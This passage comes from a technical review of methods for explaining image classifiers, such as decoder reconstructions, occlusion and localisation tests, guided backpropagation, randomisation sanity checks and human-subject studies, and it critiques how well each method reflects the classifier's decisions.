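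On easier images the differences are small. For the VGG's second-last layer on Fashion-MNIST, ClaDec trails the reference by 0.003. In the separate experiment on how long the classifier had trained, also with a VGG on Fashion-MNIST, ClaDec leads by 0.006 after 64 epochs, with standard deviations of 0.002 for ClaDec and 0.004 for the reference. In a control with random classifier weights, ClaDec trails by 0.036, so the measure responds to what the classifier has learned, though the margin after 64 epochs is small.

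The main objection is that the advantage of retraining on ClaDec's pictures may come from something similar to distillation, in which engineers train a new network on the outputs of an existing one so that it benefits from what the existing network has learned. Unlike the encoder of the reference autoencoder, the original classifier learned from labels, so its layers tend to give images of the same class similar activations, and the decoder then draws those images alike. The new classifier therefore receives pictures that the old one has already partly sorted into classes.

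Schneider and Vlachos anticipate part of this. They say that explanations must not contain knowledge from outside the inputs and training data, and that ClaDec's don't. This is correct because the labels are part of the training data. But only one of the two sets of pictures benefited from the labels, so the comparison does not isolate how well the pictures explain the classifier.

A reconstruction is supposed to reflect the classifier, so it can reasonably carry the classifier's class signal. But the new classifier can also learn from a code that means nothing to a person, as it did from the pictures that ClaDec produced when trained only on the classification loss. For example, a decoder could output a blank picture with the classifier's label encoded as a row of dots in one corner. A new classifier could learn to read the dots and would then match the VGG's accuracy of more than 45% on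 CIFAR-100, beating the reference's 37% at the second-last layer. The pictures would still show nothing about why the VGG chose a label.

Two additions would make the test more informative. Slightly blurring both sets of pictures before retraining would remove some of the faint patterns that only a network can detect. Decoding a second classifier, trained on the same labels but with a different architecture, would show how much of the advantage is specific to the classifier being explained. If the second classifier's pictures were just as useful for learning, the advantage would come mostly from the labels.

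### Covering parts of the image

An occlusion test changes the input, so it provides evidence about what the classifier uses. Schneider and Vlachos cover a 12 × 12 pixel square with the average grey of the training images. The horizontal and vertical coordinates of the square's upper left corner can each be 0, 6, 12 or 20, which gives 16 positions. Each square hides 144 of the image's 1,024 pixels, or about 14%.

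ClaDec doesn't give pixels a relevance score, so they derive one from the reconstructions. Let $\hat{X}_E$ be the reconstruction of the full image and $\hat{X}_E^{occ}$ the reconstruction after covering the set of pixels $O$. The relevance of $O$ is

$$R(O) = \sum_{i \in O} \lVert \hat{X}^{occ}_{E,i} - \hat{X}_{E,i} \rVert^2.$$

Covering something the classifier relies on should disturb its activations and therefore the reconstruction. For Grad-CAM, the relevance of a square is the sum of the map's values inside it. Schneider and Vlachos then cover the square that each method ranks highest in each image and measure the classifier's accuracy, and do the same with the lowest-ranked square. A good method should produce a large gap between the two accuracies.

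The table shows one case that suits ClaDec and one that suits Grad-CAM. The original tables label the colour photographs CIFAR-10, but the description of the experiments lists only CIFAR-100, and the accuracies also fit CIFAR-100 better.

| Classifier, images | Layer | ClaDec: highest covered | ClaDec: lowest covered | Grad-CAM: highest covered | Grad-CAM: lowest covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
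| VGG, MNIST | Last | 0.772 | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| VGG, MNIST | Third-last | 0.760 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| VGG, MNIST | Fifth-last | 0.766 | 0.994 | 0.858 | 0.947 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Last | 0.377 | 0.520 | 0.381 | 0.533 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Third-last | 0.458 | 0.462 | 0.398 | 0.502 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Fifth-last | 0.466 | 0.453 | 0.441 | 0.456 |

At the VGG's third-last layer, covering ClaDec's highest-ranked square reduces accuracy on MNIST to 76%, while covering its lowest-ranked square leaves it at 99.4%. With Grad-CAM, accuracy doesn't depend on which square is covered.

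Grad-CAM fails here because the layer's grid is only 2 × 2, so Grad-CAM has to enlarge four values to 32 × 32 pixels. The last layer has no grid, so every square gets the same score and the choice is random. That random choice gives 91.4%, lower than either figure at the third-last layer. This is probably because a map enlarged from four values has its highest and lowest points near the corners, where a centred digit has little ink, so both of Grad-CAM's squares would miss the digit.

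Across the 18 combinations of classifier, image collection and layer, ClaDec produces the larger gap in 12. It does so in eight of nine cases for the VGG but only four of nine for the ResNet, which preserves a finer grid in its later layers. The results therefore depend as much on the size of the grid as on the method. Some of the ResNet results on MNIST vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.165.

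### When the background ranks highest

ClaDec's score does not work at early layers. A decoder can reproduce almost everything from such a layer, including the grey square, and the rest of the picture stays the same. The score therefore mostly measures how much the covered pixels differed from grey.

Suppose white has a brightness of 1, the grey square 0.5 and the object 0.4. Covering white background gives a relevance of $144 \times 0.5^2 = 36$, while covering the object gives $144 \times 0.1^2 = 1.44$. The empty background therefore scores 25 times as high as the object.

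Schneider and Vlachos show this with photographs of a mouse and a woman, decoded from the VGG's fifth-last layer. In both, the square ranked most relevant lies on the white background and the one ranked least relevant covers the subject. The ResNet's accuracies suggest the same problem. At its fifth-last layer, covering the square ranked most relevant leaves the classifier slightly more accurate than covering the one ranked least relevant (46.6% against 45.3%).

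The formula has the opposite weakness at deep layers. Covering part of a shoe can change the whole reconstruction from a deep layer, but the formula counts only changes inside the covered square. Adding up the changes over the whole picture would include the rest.

Schneider and Vlachos find ClaDec's success surprising because the test suits Grad-CAM, which was designed to score pixels. But the test favours ClaDec in another respect. Grad-CAM computes its map from the uncovered image and has to predict the effect of covering each square, while ClaDec's score requires passing all 16 covered images through the classifier up to the chosen layer. When that is the last layer, the method has the class scores for each covered image before it ranks the squares, and those scores are enough to check which square changes the label.

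A fairer baseline would use the same 16 covered images without a decoder and rank the squares by how much covering each one changes the activations, $\lVert L(X^{occ}) - L(X)\rVert^2$. If this worked as well as ClaDec's score, the reconstructions would add nothing to the ranking. Schneider and Vlachos do not report such a baseline.

Even a perfect ranking on an occlusion test would not show that the reconstruction depicts the right objects. The score depends only on how much the reconstruction changes, so a decoder could draw a chair where the image has a table and still rank the table's square correctly.

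### Grey squares and generated patches

Covering part of an image with a grey square removes content but also adds a new shape. The ResNet's accuracy on uncovered MNIST digits was above 99%. Covering the square that ClaDec ranked lowest at the fifth-last layer reduced accuracy to 77.3%, although it should have had little effect. Schneider and Vlachos suggest that the classifier can mistake a grey square in the background for a 0 or for part of an 8 or 9. If so, much of the drop comes from the added shape. Du and colleagues have a similar concern about any method whose altered images look unlike the classifier's training data.

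Schneider and Vlachos cite a method by Agarwal and Nguyen that removes part of an image and uses a generative network to fill the gap with something realistic. For example, replacing a ball on a lawn with grass is less likely to confuse a classifier than covering it with a grey block.

In-filling can make a region look less important than it is, because the replacement comes from the generator's image prior. If the square covers a dog's ear, the generator will probably produce another ear. The classifier's score would then hardly change, and the ear would seem irrelevant. Since a grey patch can make a region look more important than it is, a result that holds with both kinds of patch is more convincing than a result from only one.

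Whatever patch is used, measuring accuracy can also penalise a method for finding the true cause of an error. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a wolf "dog" because of a leash in the picture. Covering the leash might correct the label and raise accuracy, which would count against the method that identified the leash. Such cases are rare on MNIST, where classifiers label nearly every image correctly, but they could matter on CIFAR-100. Counting how often the classifier's own label changes would avoid this problem.

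### Finding the object

Localisation tests compare an explanation with boxes people have drawn around objects. These tests need a map of relevant pixels, so they work for guided feature inversion, which searches for a mask, but not for a plain reconstruction.

Du and colleagues used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, except for 1,762 with poor annotations. They kept the pixels whose score exceeded a multiple of the map's average and drew the smallest rectangle around them. The rectangle counts as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box is more than half the area the two cover together. They chose the multiple for their method using 1,000 training images.

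| Method | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Real-time saliency (a trained mask network) | 36.9% |
| Guided feature inversion | 38.2% |
| Gradient saliency map | 41.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 42.0% |
| Optimised mask without layer matching | 43.2% |
| CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM | 48.1% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 57.8% |

Guided feature inversion comes second, but its score depends heavily on which layer supplies the channels for the mask. Du and colleagues got 38.2% from the last convolutional layer of VGG-19 and 49.2% from the one before it, which has the same grid size and number of channels. That 11-point difference is much larger than the method's 3.5-point lead over a simple gradient map.

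Without any threshold, the method found 49.9% of the objects, which Du and colleagues take as evidence that it suppresses the background well. But the rectangle must then surround every pixel with a score above zero, which is probably most of the picture when the mask is smooth. A rectangle around the entire photograph would count as correct whenever the object's box fills more than half of the photograph. Some of the 49.9% may therefore be due to the size of the objects.

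The pointing game is a simpler test that takes the class into account. It checks whether the highest point of the map for a class falls inside a box around an object of that class. On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC07, guided feature inversion scored 0.547, compared with 0.550 for Grad-CAM and 0.531 for a gradient map. Always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 0.483, because photographers tend to put objects there. Guided feature inversion improved on that baseline by only 6.4 percentage points.

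Du and colleagues also tested how well the first stage of their method, which uses no class score, finds the main foreground objects in 5,000 pictures. It did slightly better than two of the six specialised methods in the comparison. This shows that VGG-19's late layers respond strongly to foreground objects, but the test doesn't evaluate an explanation, because it involves no particular decision.

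A map can highlight the object without showing the evidence the classifier used. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and fail the test, while a map that highlighted the boat would pass without revealing the classifier's reliance on water. Explanations score well when they match what people think the classifier should look at, so the test would penalise a faithful method when the classifier relies on something else, which is when an explanation is most needed.

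A map can also fail by being too precise. Suppose the box around a dog measures 100 × 100 pixels and the classifier uses only the head, which fits into a 40 × 40 box. A map that highlighted just the head would have an overlap of $1{,}600 / 10{,}000 = 0.16$ and count as an error. Suhail and colleagues' masks of a few per cent, such as the one that kept mostly an otter's face and fur, might do badly for this reason.

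### Classifiers whose reasons are known

In all these tests, nobody knows the correct explanation. One solution is to construct a task in which the relevant evidence is known in advance. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek, uses computer-generated scenes of simple objects and questions about them, such as what colour the small sphere is. The program that generates a scene records which pixels belong to the objects each question is about, so researchers can measure how much of an explanation's relevance falls on those objects. This still assumes that a network uses those objects when it answers correctly.

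Researchers have more control when they plant a shortcut themselves. They can add a coloured mark to every training image of one class, then check that the classifier relies on it by adding the mark to images of other classes. If a marked photograph of a dog is labelled "ship", the mark affects the classifier's decision. The test of Grad-CAM does the reverse. It uses a classifier built to ignore the lower part of its input, so any relevance Grad-CAM assigns there is an error.

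Schneider and Vlachos, Neukirch and colleagues, Du and colleagues, and Mahendran and Vedaldi report no test of this kind for their methods, so it seems to be an open question whether a person or a program could use a decoder's picture to identify a planted shortcut.

A suitable experiment would need few resources. Researchers could train one classifier on images where a 4 × 4 pixel mark appears on every ship and nowhere else, and another on images where the same mark appears at random. They would then decode the same marked images from the same layer of both classifiers. An explanation would pass if the mark was visible in the first classifier's reconstructions and missing or much fainter in the second's.

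The decoders would have to train on images marked at random. If only ships carried the mark in training, a decoder could draw it whenever the activations indicated a ship, just as the HOG decoders coloured lawns green. The mark would then appear in the reconstruction even if the classifier had ignored it and used the ship's shape.

ClaDec could mislead about either classifier. The mark occupies only 16 of 1,024 pixels, so a decoder trained on squared error might leave it out although the first classifier depends on it. The second classifier might retain the mark without using it, as the networks in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments retained irrelevant colours and textures, and the mark could then appear in the reconstruction. Repeating the experiment with marks of different sizes would show how large a feature must be for a reconstruction to reveal that the classifier relies on it.

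## Can people judge an explanation by looking at it?

Readers of a paper usually see a reconstruction without any test results for that image, so they may mistake a sharp picture of the right object for evidence that the method works. Two older methods, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, produce convincing pictures that hardly depend on the class they are supposed to explain.

### Sharp pictures that ignore the class

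Both methods start from the score for one class and work backwards through the classifier to the pixels, much as a gradient saliency map does. They differ in how they treat ReLUs, the units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Let $y$ be a ReLU's input when the classifier processes the image, and let $R$ be the gradient that reaches the unit on the way back.

The ordinary gradient passes $R$ on only if $y$ was positive, because a unit that output zero had no effect on the score. Zeiler and Fergus's DeconvNet passes $R$ on only if $R$ itself is positive, whatever the value of $y$. This check is called the backward ReLU. Guided backpropagation applies both checks.

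| $y$ | $R$ | Saliency map passes on | DeconvNet passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the unit was active and counted against the class. The saliency map keeps this information, while the other two methods delete it.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, compared the three methods on a photograph of a tabby cat, using the classifier VGG-16. The saliency map was noisy and changed a lot when they chose a different class. The other two methods produced much cleaner pictures, but these stayed almost the same even for classes chosen at random. They then used each method to produce pictures for two random classes per photograph, across 10,000 ImageNet photographs,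 and measured the distance between the two pictures. The average distance was much larger for saliency maps than for the other methods.

They also made tiny changes to a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The saliency map changed considerably, but the pictures from DeconvNet and guided backpropagation barely changed. A picture that stays nearly the same when the label changes can't explain why the classifier chose either label.

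### Why the image comes back

Nie and colleagues explain these results using a small network with one layer of random filters, then ReLUs, then random output weights that produce the class scores. Each filter covers only a small patch of the image. For example, suppose a patch has two pixels with values $(1, 0)$, and the filters are $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The network has two copies of each filter, one with an output weight of +1 and one with −1. A filter is active if its dot product with the patch is positive, so only the copies of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are active.

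- The saliency map adds up the active filters, multiplied by their output weights. The +1 and −1 copies cancel, which leaves $(0, 0)$.
- DeconvNet adds up all the filters with positive output weights, active or not. These also cancel, which again leaves $(0, 0)$.
- Guided backpropagation adds up only the active filters with positive output weights. The sum is $(1, 1) + (1, -1) = (2, 0)$, which is the patch multiplied by two.

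With random weights, the first two sums don't cancel exactly, and the remainder is noise. The third sum still approximates the patch. If $w$ is a filter, $V$ its output weight and $c$ the standard deviation of both kinds of weights, the average contribution of a filter is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(V,0)\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot y>0)\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert},$$

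where $y$ now stands for the patch. Active filters can lean to any side of the patch, so their sideways parts average out, but they all point partly in the patch's direction. The class enters only through $V$. Once the backward ReLU has removed the negative values, $V$ has the same positive average for every class, so the result doesn't depend on the class. (Strictly, the formula scales every patch to the same length, so the picture is only an approximate copy of the image.)

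The number of filters needed for this averaging grows roughly with the number of weights in each filter, divided by the square of the acceptable error. A 3 × 3 filter for colour images has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires a few thousand filters at most. If every unit instead saw a whole colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the same error would require about 15 million units. On smaller pictures, Nie and colleagues found that a network with 70,000 units that each saw the whole image gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with only 64 filters. The sharpness therefore comes largely from the small size of the filters, which does not depend on what a network has learned.

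DeconvNet gives only noise in this small network but sharp pictures in VGG-16, because VGG-16 uses max-pooling. Max-pooling keeps only the largest output in each small group of units and sends the gradient back only to that unit. An inactive unit outputs zero and is rarely the largest, so pooling rarely sends the gradient to inactive units. This largely replaces the check on $y$ that DeconvNet leaves out. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to their random network, DeconvNet produced a recognisable picture instead of noise.

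In a trained network, the recovery is only partial because the first filters respond mainly to edges, so smooth patches tend to drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more. But the fully connected layers send back almost the same picture for every class. When Nie and colleagues kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers and gave its fully connected layers random weights, guided backpropagation still produced almost the same picture.

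Nie and colleagues describe this image recovery as "unrelated to the network decisions". That is a little too strong for a trained network, because its convolutional layers, which were trained for classification, determine which patches survive. The picture can therefore contain some information about the network but almost none about why one class scored highest. This warning applies even more to a decoder, because it is explicitly trained to restore the image.

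### Networks with random weights or random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two randomisation tests for explanation methods. The first replaces a classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the explanations before and after. The second trains a new network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its explanations should differ from those of a properly trained one.

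For example, they imagine assigning random diagnoses to CT scans. An explanation that stayed the same under the random diagnoses could not have explained anything about how the scans relate to the correct ones.

The plain gradient map and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation pictures barely changed when the weights were randomized, regardless of the network or image collection. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation picture by a Grad-CAM map.

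The results were less clear for gradient × input and integrated gradients, two methods that multiply gradients by the input's pixel values. Adebayo and colleagues applied them to a photograph of a junco, a small bird, and randomised the classifier Inception v3 in 17 stages. The bird's outline was still visible in the explanations after several stages, so a viewer who recognised it would have thought that little had changed. But the signs of the pixel scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately.

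The pictures from networks trained on shuffled labels are even more misleading. For a handwritten 0 from MNIST, guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, and the two methods that multiply by the input still showed its shape. Multiplying by the input has this effect because the background of an MNIST image is zero, which makes the product zero there whatever the gradient is. Even random gradients will produce a picture in the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate explanations, although the network had learned nothing that would help it recognise a new 0.

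Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. The two looked strikingly similar. A viewer who knows that the label is "bird" will readily see the bird's edges as the reason for it, which the researchers call a risk of confirmation bias.

Even an untrained network can bring out edges. In a network that applies a single 3 × 3 filter, passes the outputs through ReLUs and adds them up, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform area, this pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the gradient map even if the filter is random.

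Whether a method passes also depends partly on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps changed visibly as the weights were randomized, but by structural similarity they stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's maps did. A numerical measure can therefore improve on visual inspection only if it measures the aspect of the picture that people will interpret.

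### When the task confounds the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can make a good method fail. A correct explanation of a trained MNIST classifier should highlight the digit, but a random network may also respond mostly to the digit because the picture contains nothing else. The maps for the two networks would then look alike even if the method depended fully on the network. ImageNet photographs may have a similar problem, since many show one object in the centre.

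In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare maps across several tasks. For an image $x$, they define the effect of the network on the map as

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\Pr(t\mid x),$$

where $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random network. The last factor is the probability that an image like $x$ belongs to task $t$. Adebayo and colleagues' test corresponds to using only the ordinary task.

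Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than a random one. For one task, they removed half of the digit from some MNIST images and trained a network to detect whether half was missing. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network, even on complete digits.

In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the digit and another to identify what was added, if anything, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. They also joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label each pair by one of the pictures. The maps for the trained network highlighted only the picture that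 determined the label, while those for an untrained network highlighted both.

These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the network, but not Nie and colleagues' finding about classes, because Yona and Greenfeld changed the network and not the class. Both findings make sense if guided backpropagation shows the patches that the convolutional layers let through. A network that only has to name digits can learn to filter out circles, which then disappear from the picture whichever digit one asks about.

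Yona and Greenfeld conclude that passing a randomisation test is too weak a requirement for choosing between methods, since both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed their test. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes more broadly from the dispute that no such test can establish a method's validity independently of the task. Users will normally look at the pictures, so even with a perfect numerical measure, someone would still have to check that the conclusions they draw are useful.

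### A randomisation test for decoders

The standard test does not carry over directly to decoders. If researchers randomised the classifier's weights and kept the old decoder, the decoder would receive activations unlike any it had trained on, and its pictures would almost certainly become incoherent. The method would pass the test, but only because the decoder no longer matched the classifier.

Training a new decoder for the random network would probably make the pictures good again, as it did when Schneider and Vlachos decoded an untrained classifier. Their pictures were about as sharp as the reference autoencoder's, but some garments had changed in shape or detail. A viewer who didn't know the classifier was untrained could easily take a changed shape as a sign of what it had learned.

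By the standard of Adebayo and colleagues, such similar pictures would count as a failure. But the decoder may have worked correctly, because the random network does retain the image. The mistake would be to interpret the picture as an explanation of a decision.

Results from training on shuffled labels are also hard to interpret. A network can memorise random labels only by telling individual images apart, so it might retain more detail than an ordinary classifier. Its reconstructions could look better even though it has learned nothing that applies to new images.

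Yona and Greenfeld's pictures of digits with added shapes would make a better test. Researchers could train one classifier to name the digit and another to name the shape, then train several decoders for each on the same pictures, starting from different random weights. They would need several because two decoders never produce exactly the same picture, even for the same classifier. If reconstructions from two decoders differed by 0.020 on average for the same classifier and by 0.021 for different classifiers, nearly all of the visible difference could come from the decoders. If the second figure were 0.100, most of the difference would have to come from the classifiers.

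People could also take this test. They would sort the reconstructions into "digit" and "shape" without knowing which classifier each came from. If they did no better than chance, they could not identify even the task a classifier had learned by looking at its reconstructions. If they did better, the reconstructions would reflect what each classifier retained, though not necessarily what it used.

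Giulivi and colleagues trained a second decoder for the same classifier but compared the results only by eye. Without a measurement of how much the two decoders differed, it is hard to tell how large a difference between two classifiers' reconstructions must be to be meaningful.

### How viewers misread reconstructions

Blur is easy to misread because the viewer can't see where it came from. Schneider and Vlachos warn that people unfamiliar with decoders may attribute the decoder's distortions to the classifier. The reference autoencoder guards against this mistake, but it doesn't stop viewers from concluding that the classifier did not need the missing detail.

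Sharp detail can mislead in the opposite direction. Drexlin and colleagues gave their decoder the patch tokens of one photograph and the register tokens of another, for example patch tokens from a city at dusk and register tokens from towers in daylight. In 19 of 20 combinations, the brightness of the decoded scene shifted towards that of the second photograph. The decoded picture combines the scene from one photograph with lighting from another, and viewers can't tell from the picture which came from where, just as they can't tell which details came from an image prior.

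Readers can easily mistake coloured comparison images for saliency maps. In ClaDec's comparison images, red marks pixels that are brighter in the reference. Drexlin and colleagues use red where adding register tokens reduced the reconstruction error and blue where it increased the error. In the saliency maps in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), red marks pixels that support a label and blue marks pixels that count against it. Only the colours in the saliency maps concern relevance to a decision, so a reader who applies the meaning of one colour scheme to another will misinterpret the picture.

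Some of Drexlin and colleagues' other maps show only how much two versions of a generated image differ. These maps don't show errors, because a newly generated image has no original to compare it with. The researchers state this in the caption, but a reader who skips it could mistake a bright area for an improvement.

Finally, the examples in a paper may not be typical. Drexlin and colleagues measured the reconstruction error that remained after correcting for average colour. Adding registers reduced this error by 5.3% on average but increased it in about 22% of cases. They tested 5,000 images with three decoders each, so the error increased in more than 3,000 cases, enough to illustrate the opposite conclusion. They label their pictures as illustrative and report the results for all the images, so readers don't have to rely on the selected examples. When a paper shows a striking reconstruction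 of a misclassified image, it would similarly help to know how many other errors the researchers examined and how many of those reconstructions were equally revealing.

### What people notice

Schneider and Vlachos tested whether people without technical training could understand ClaDec's reconstructions. They recruited 59 participants through Prolific, 49 of whom did not know what deep learning was. Each participant compared five pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST with their reconstructions from the second-last layer of a VGG classifier, and described in their own words what the classifier had kept or changed. The study used 100 pictures and collected 295 answers.

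Participants mentioned the overall shape in 66% of the answers, a specific feature in 40%, colour or grey tone in 29% and pattern or texture in 24%. When they mentioned shape, they nearly always said that the classifier had preserved it. Schneider and Vlachos judged 98% of the answers valid, meaning that the answers described clearly visible differences. In about 2% of the answers, participants noted that the reconstruction looked like another class. One participant wrote that a sweater had lost its pattern and zip and had become a shirt.

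Schneider and Vlachos note that the instructions may have influenced these results by naming shape, texture and grey tone as examples. About 15% of the answers described only differences, even though the question also asked what the classifier had kept.

Schneider and Vlachos did not show participants the reference reconstruction, because they wanted to avoid overloading them and because the reference was close to the original. The reference error for this layer was about a sixth of ClaDec's, which partly supports the second reason. But without the reference, participants could not separate the decoder's distortions from the classifier's, and only 1% of the answers mentioned artefacts.

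The study tested whether people can describe the differences between two pictures. Schneider and Vlachos conclude that non-experts can identify concepts that are "relevant (or irrelevant)" to the classification, but a participant could give a valid answer without learning anything about the classifier. For example, "the shape is the same but the texture is gone" would also have been valid if the second picture had been a blurred copy of the first. A control group that saw reconstructions from an untrained classifier would have shown how much of the 98% depended on what the classifier had learned.

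### Guessing the classifier's label

Giulivi and colleagues gave participants the harder task of guessing the classifier's label. They assumed that people who understand a classifier can predict what it will do. The participants were graduate students taking subjects related to machine learning. Each saw 30 photographs, 16 that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly and 14 incorrectly, without being told which were which.

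One group saw each photograph with its Perception Visualization, the reconstruction partly covered in white using a Grad-CAM map. The other group saw an ordinary Grad-CAM explanation. For each photograph, participants chose from four labels and "I just can't tell". The labels included the classifier's answer and at least one object in the photograph.

| Group | Participants | Correct guesses when the classifier was wrong | Correct guesses when the classifier was right |
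|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Visualization | 40 | 35.0% | 75.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 58 | 8.3% | 95.9% |

When the classifier was wrong, the Grad-CAM group did much worse than the 25% expected from random guessing among the four labels. This is probably because most of them named the object they saw in the photograph, a strategy that works only when the classifier is right.

The reconstructions must have given the Perception Visualization group some information about the classifier's mistakes, because the group's better results on the errors can't be explained merely by poor pictures confusing participants into guessing. If about a third of the answers had been random guesses and the rest had named the visible object, accuracy would have been about 75% when the classifier was right, as observed, but only about 8% when it was wrong. Giulivi and colleagues reasonably take the better results as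 evidence that the decoder did more than copy the input.

The Perception Visualization group did better on errors but considerably worse on correct predictions. Over all 30 photographs, the two groups were almost equal, at about 57% for Perception Visualization and 55% for Grad-CAM. But the classifier was wrong on nearly half of these photographs, far more than a good classifier normally would be. At the same rates on errors and correct predictions, a classifier that was wrong 10% of the time would give about 71% for Perception Visualization and 87% for Grad-CAM. Perception Visualization would do better overall only if the classifier was wrong more than 43% of the time. It is therefore better suited to a developer who is already examining errors, the use Giulivi and colleagues had in mind, than to a user who doesn't know whether to trust a label.

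The groups also differed in size, although a web application assigned participants to them in turn. More people evidently abandoned the Perception Visualization survey, perhaps because the pictures were so unclear. Those who finished may have been more patient or more skilled, but this probably doesn't explain the whole result. If 18 more people had finished that survey and done no better than the Grad-CAM group on the errors, its average on them would still have been about 27%.

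Another limitation is that participants saw an explanation of the same prediction they had to guess. A caption giving the classifier's label would have let everyone score 100% without explaining anything. If the reconstruction of a neon sign looks like a television, a participant can choose "television" without understanding why the classifier chose that label.

### Predicting new images

Alqaraawi and colleagues avoided this problem by showing participants explanations for some images and asking about others. They used a VGG-16 that detects objects in everyday photographs and a saliency method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a class score backwards through the network to the pixels. Each of the 64 participants saw 14 new photographs and predicted whether the network would detect a cat in seven of them and a horse in the other seven.

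To help with each prediction, participants saw 12 similar photographs from the network's training set. The network had correctly detected the animal in six, missed it in three and falsely detected it in three. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these 12 examples. Independently of that, half saw the network's numerical scores. Everyone received £8, plus 50 pence for each correct answer.

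Participants who saw saliency maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not ($p = 0.045$). The difference is less than one extra correct answer out of 14, and random guessing would get about half of the questions right. The maps did help people name features that the network responded to. For instance, someone might infer from a map that the network recognises trains partly by the rails below them. They couldn't tell from this alone whether the rails in a new photograph would be enough, or what the network would do if something else in the picture counted against a train.

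Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that researchers should look beyond explanations of single images. Reconstructions might do better than saliency maps in such an experiment because they show content as well as location, but neither the ClaDec study nor the Perception Visualization study tested this. Participants would have to see reconstructions for the 12 examples and then predict the label of a new photograph without seeing its reconstruction. A second group should see reconstructions from the reference autoencoder, to check that any benefit doesn't come just from seeing more pictures.

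It would also help to ask participants how confident they are, because explanations can raise trust without improving understanding. Alqaraawi and colleagues mention a study by Lai and Tan in which people tried to identify deceptive reviews with a computer's help. Highlighted words made them trust the computer's predictions more, even when the words were chosen at random. In an experiment by Ribeiro and his co-authors, by contrast, explanations rightly made people trust a classifier less, because it distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. That classifier had one flaw that an image could easily reveal. A small gap in the loop of a 9 is much harder to judge, because viewers have no similar background knowledge to help them tell whether the gap comes from the classifier or the decoder.
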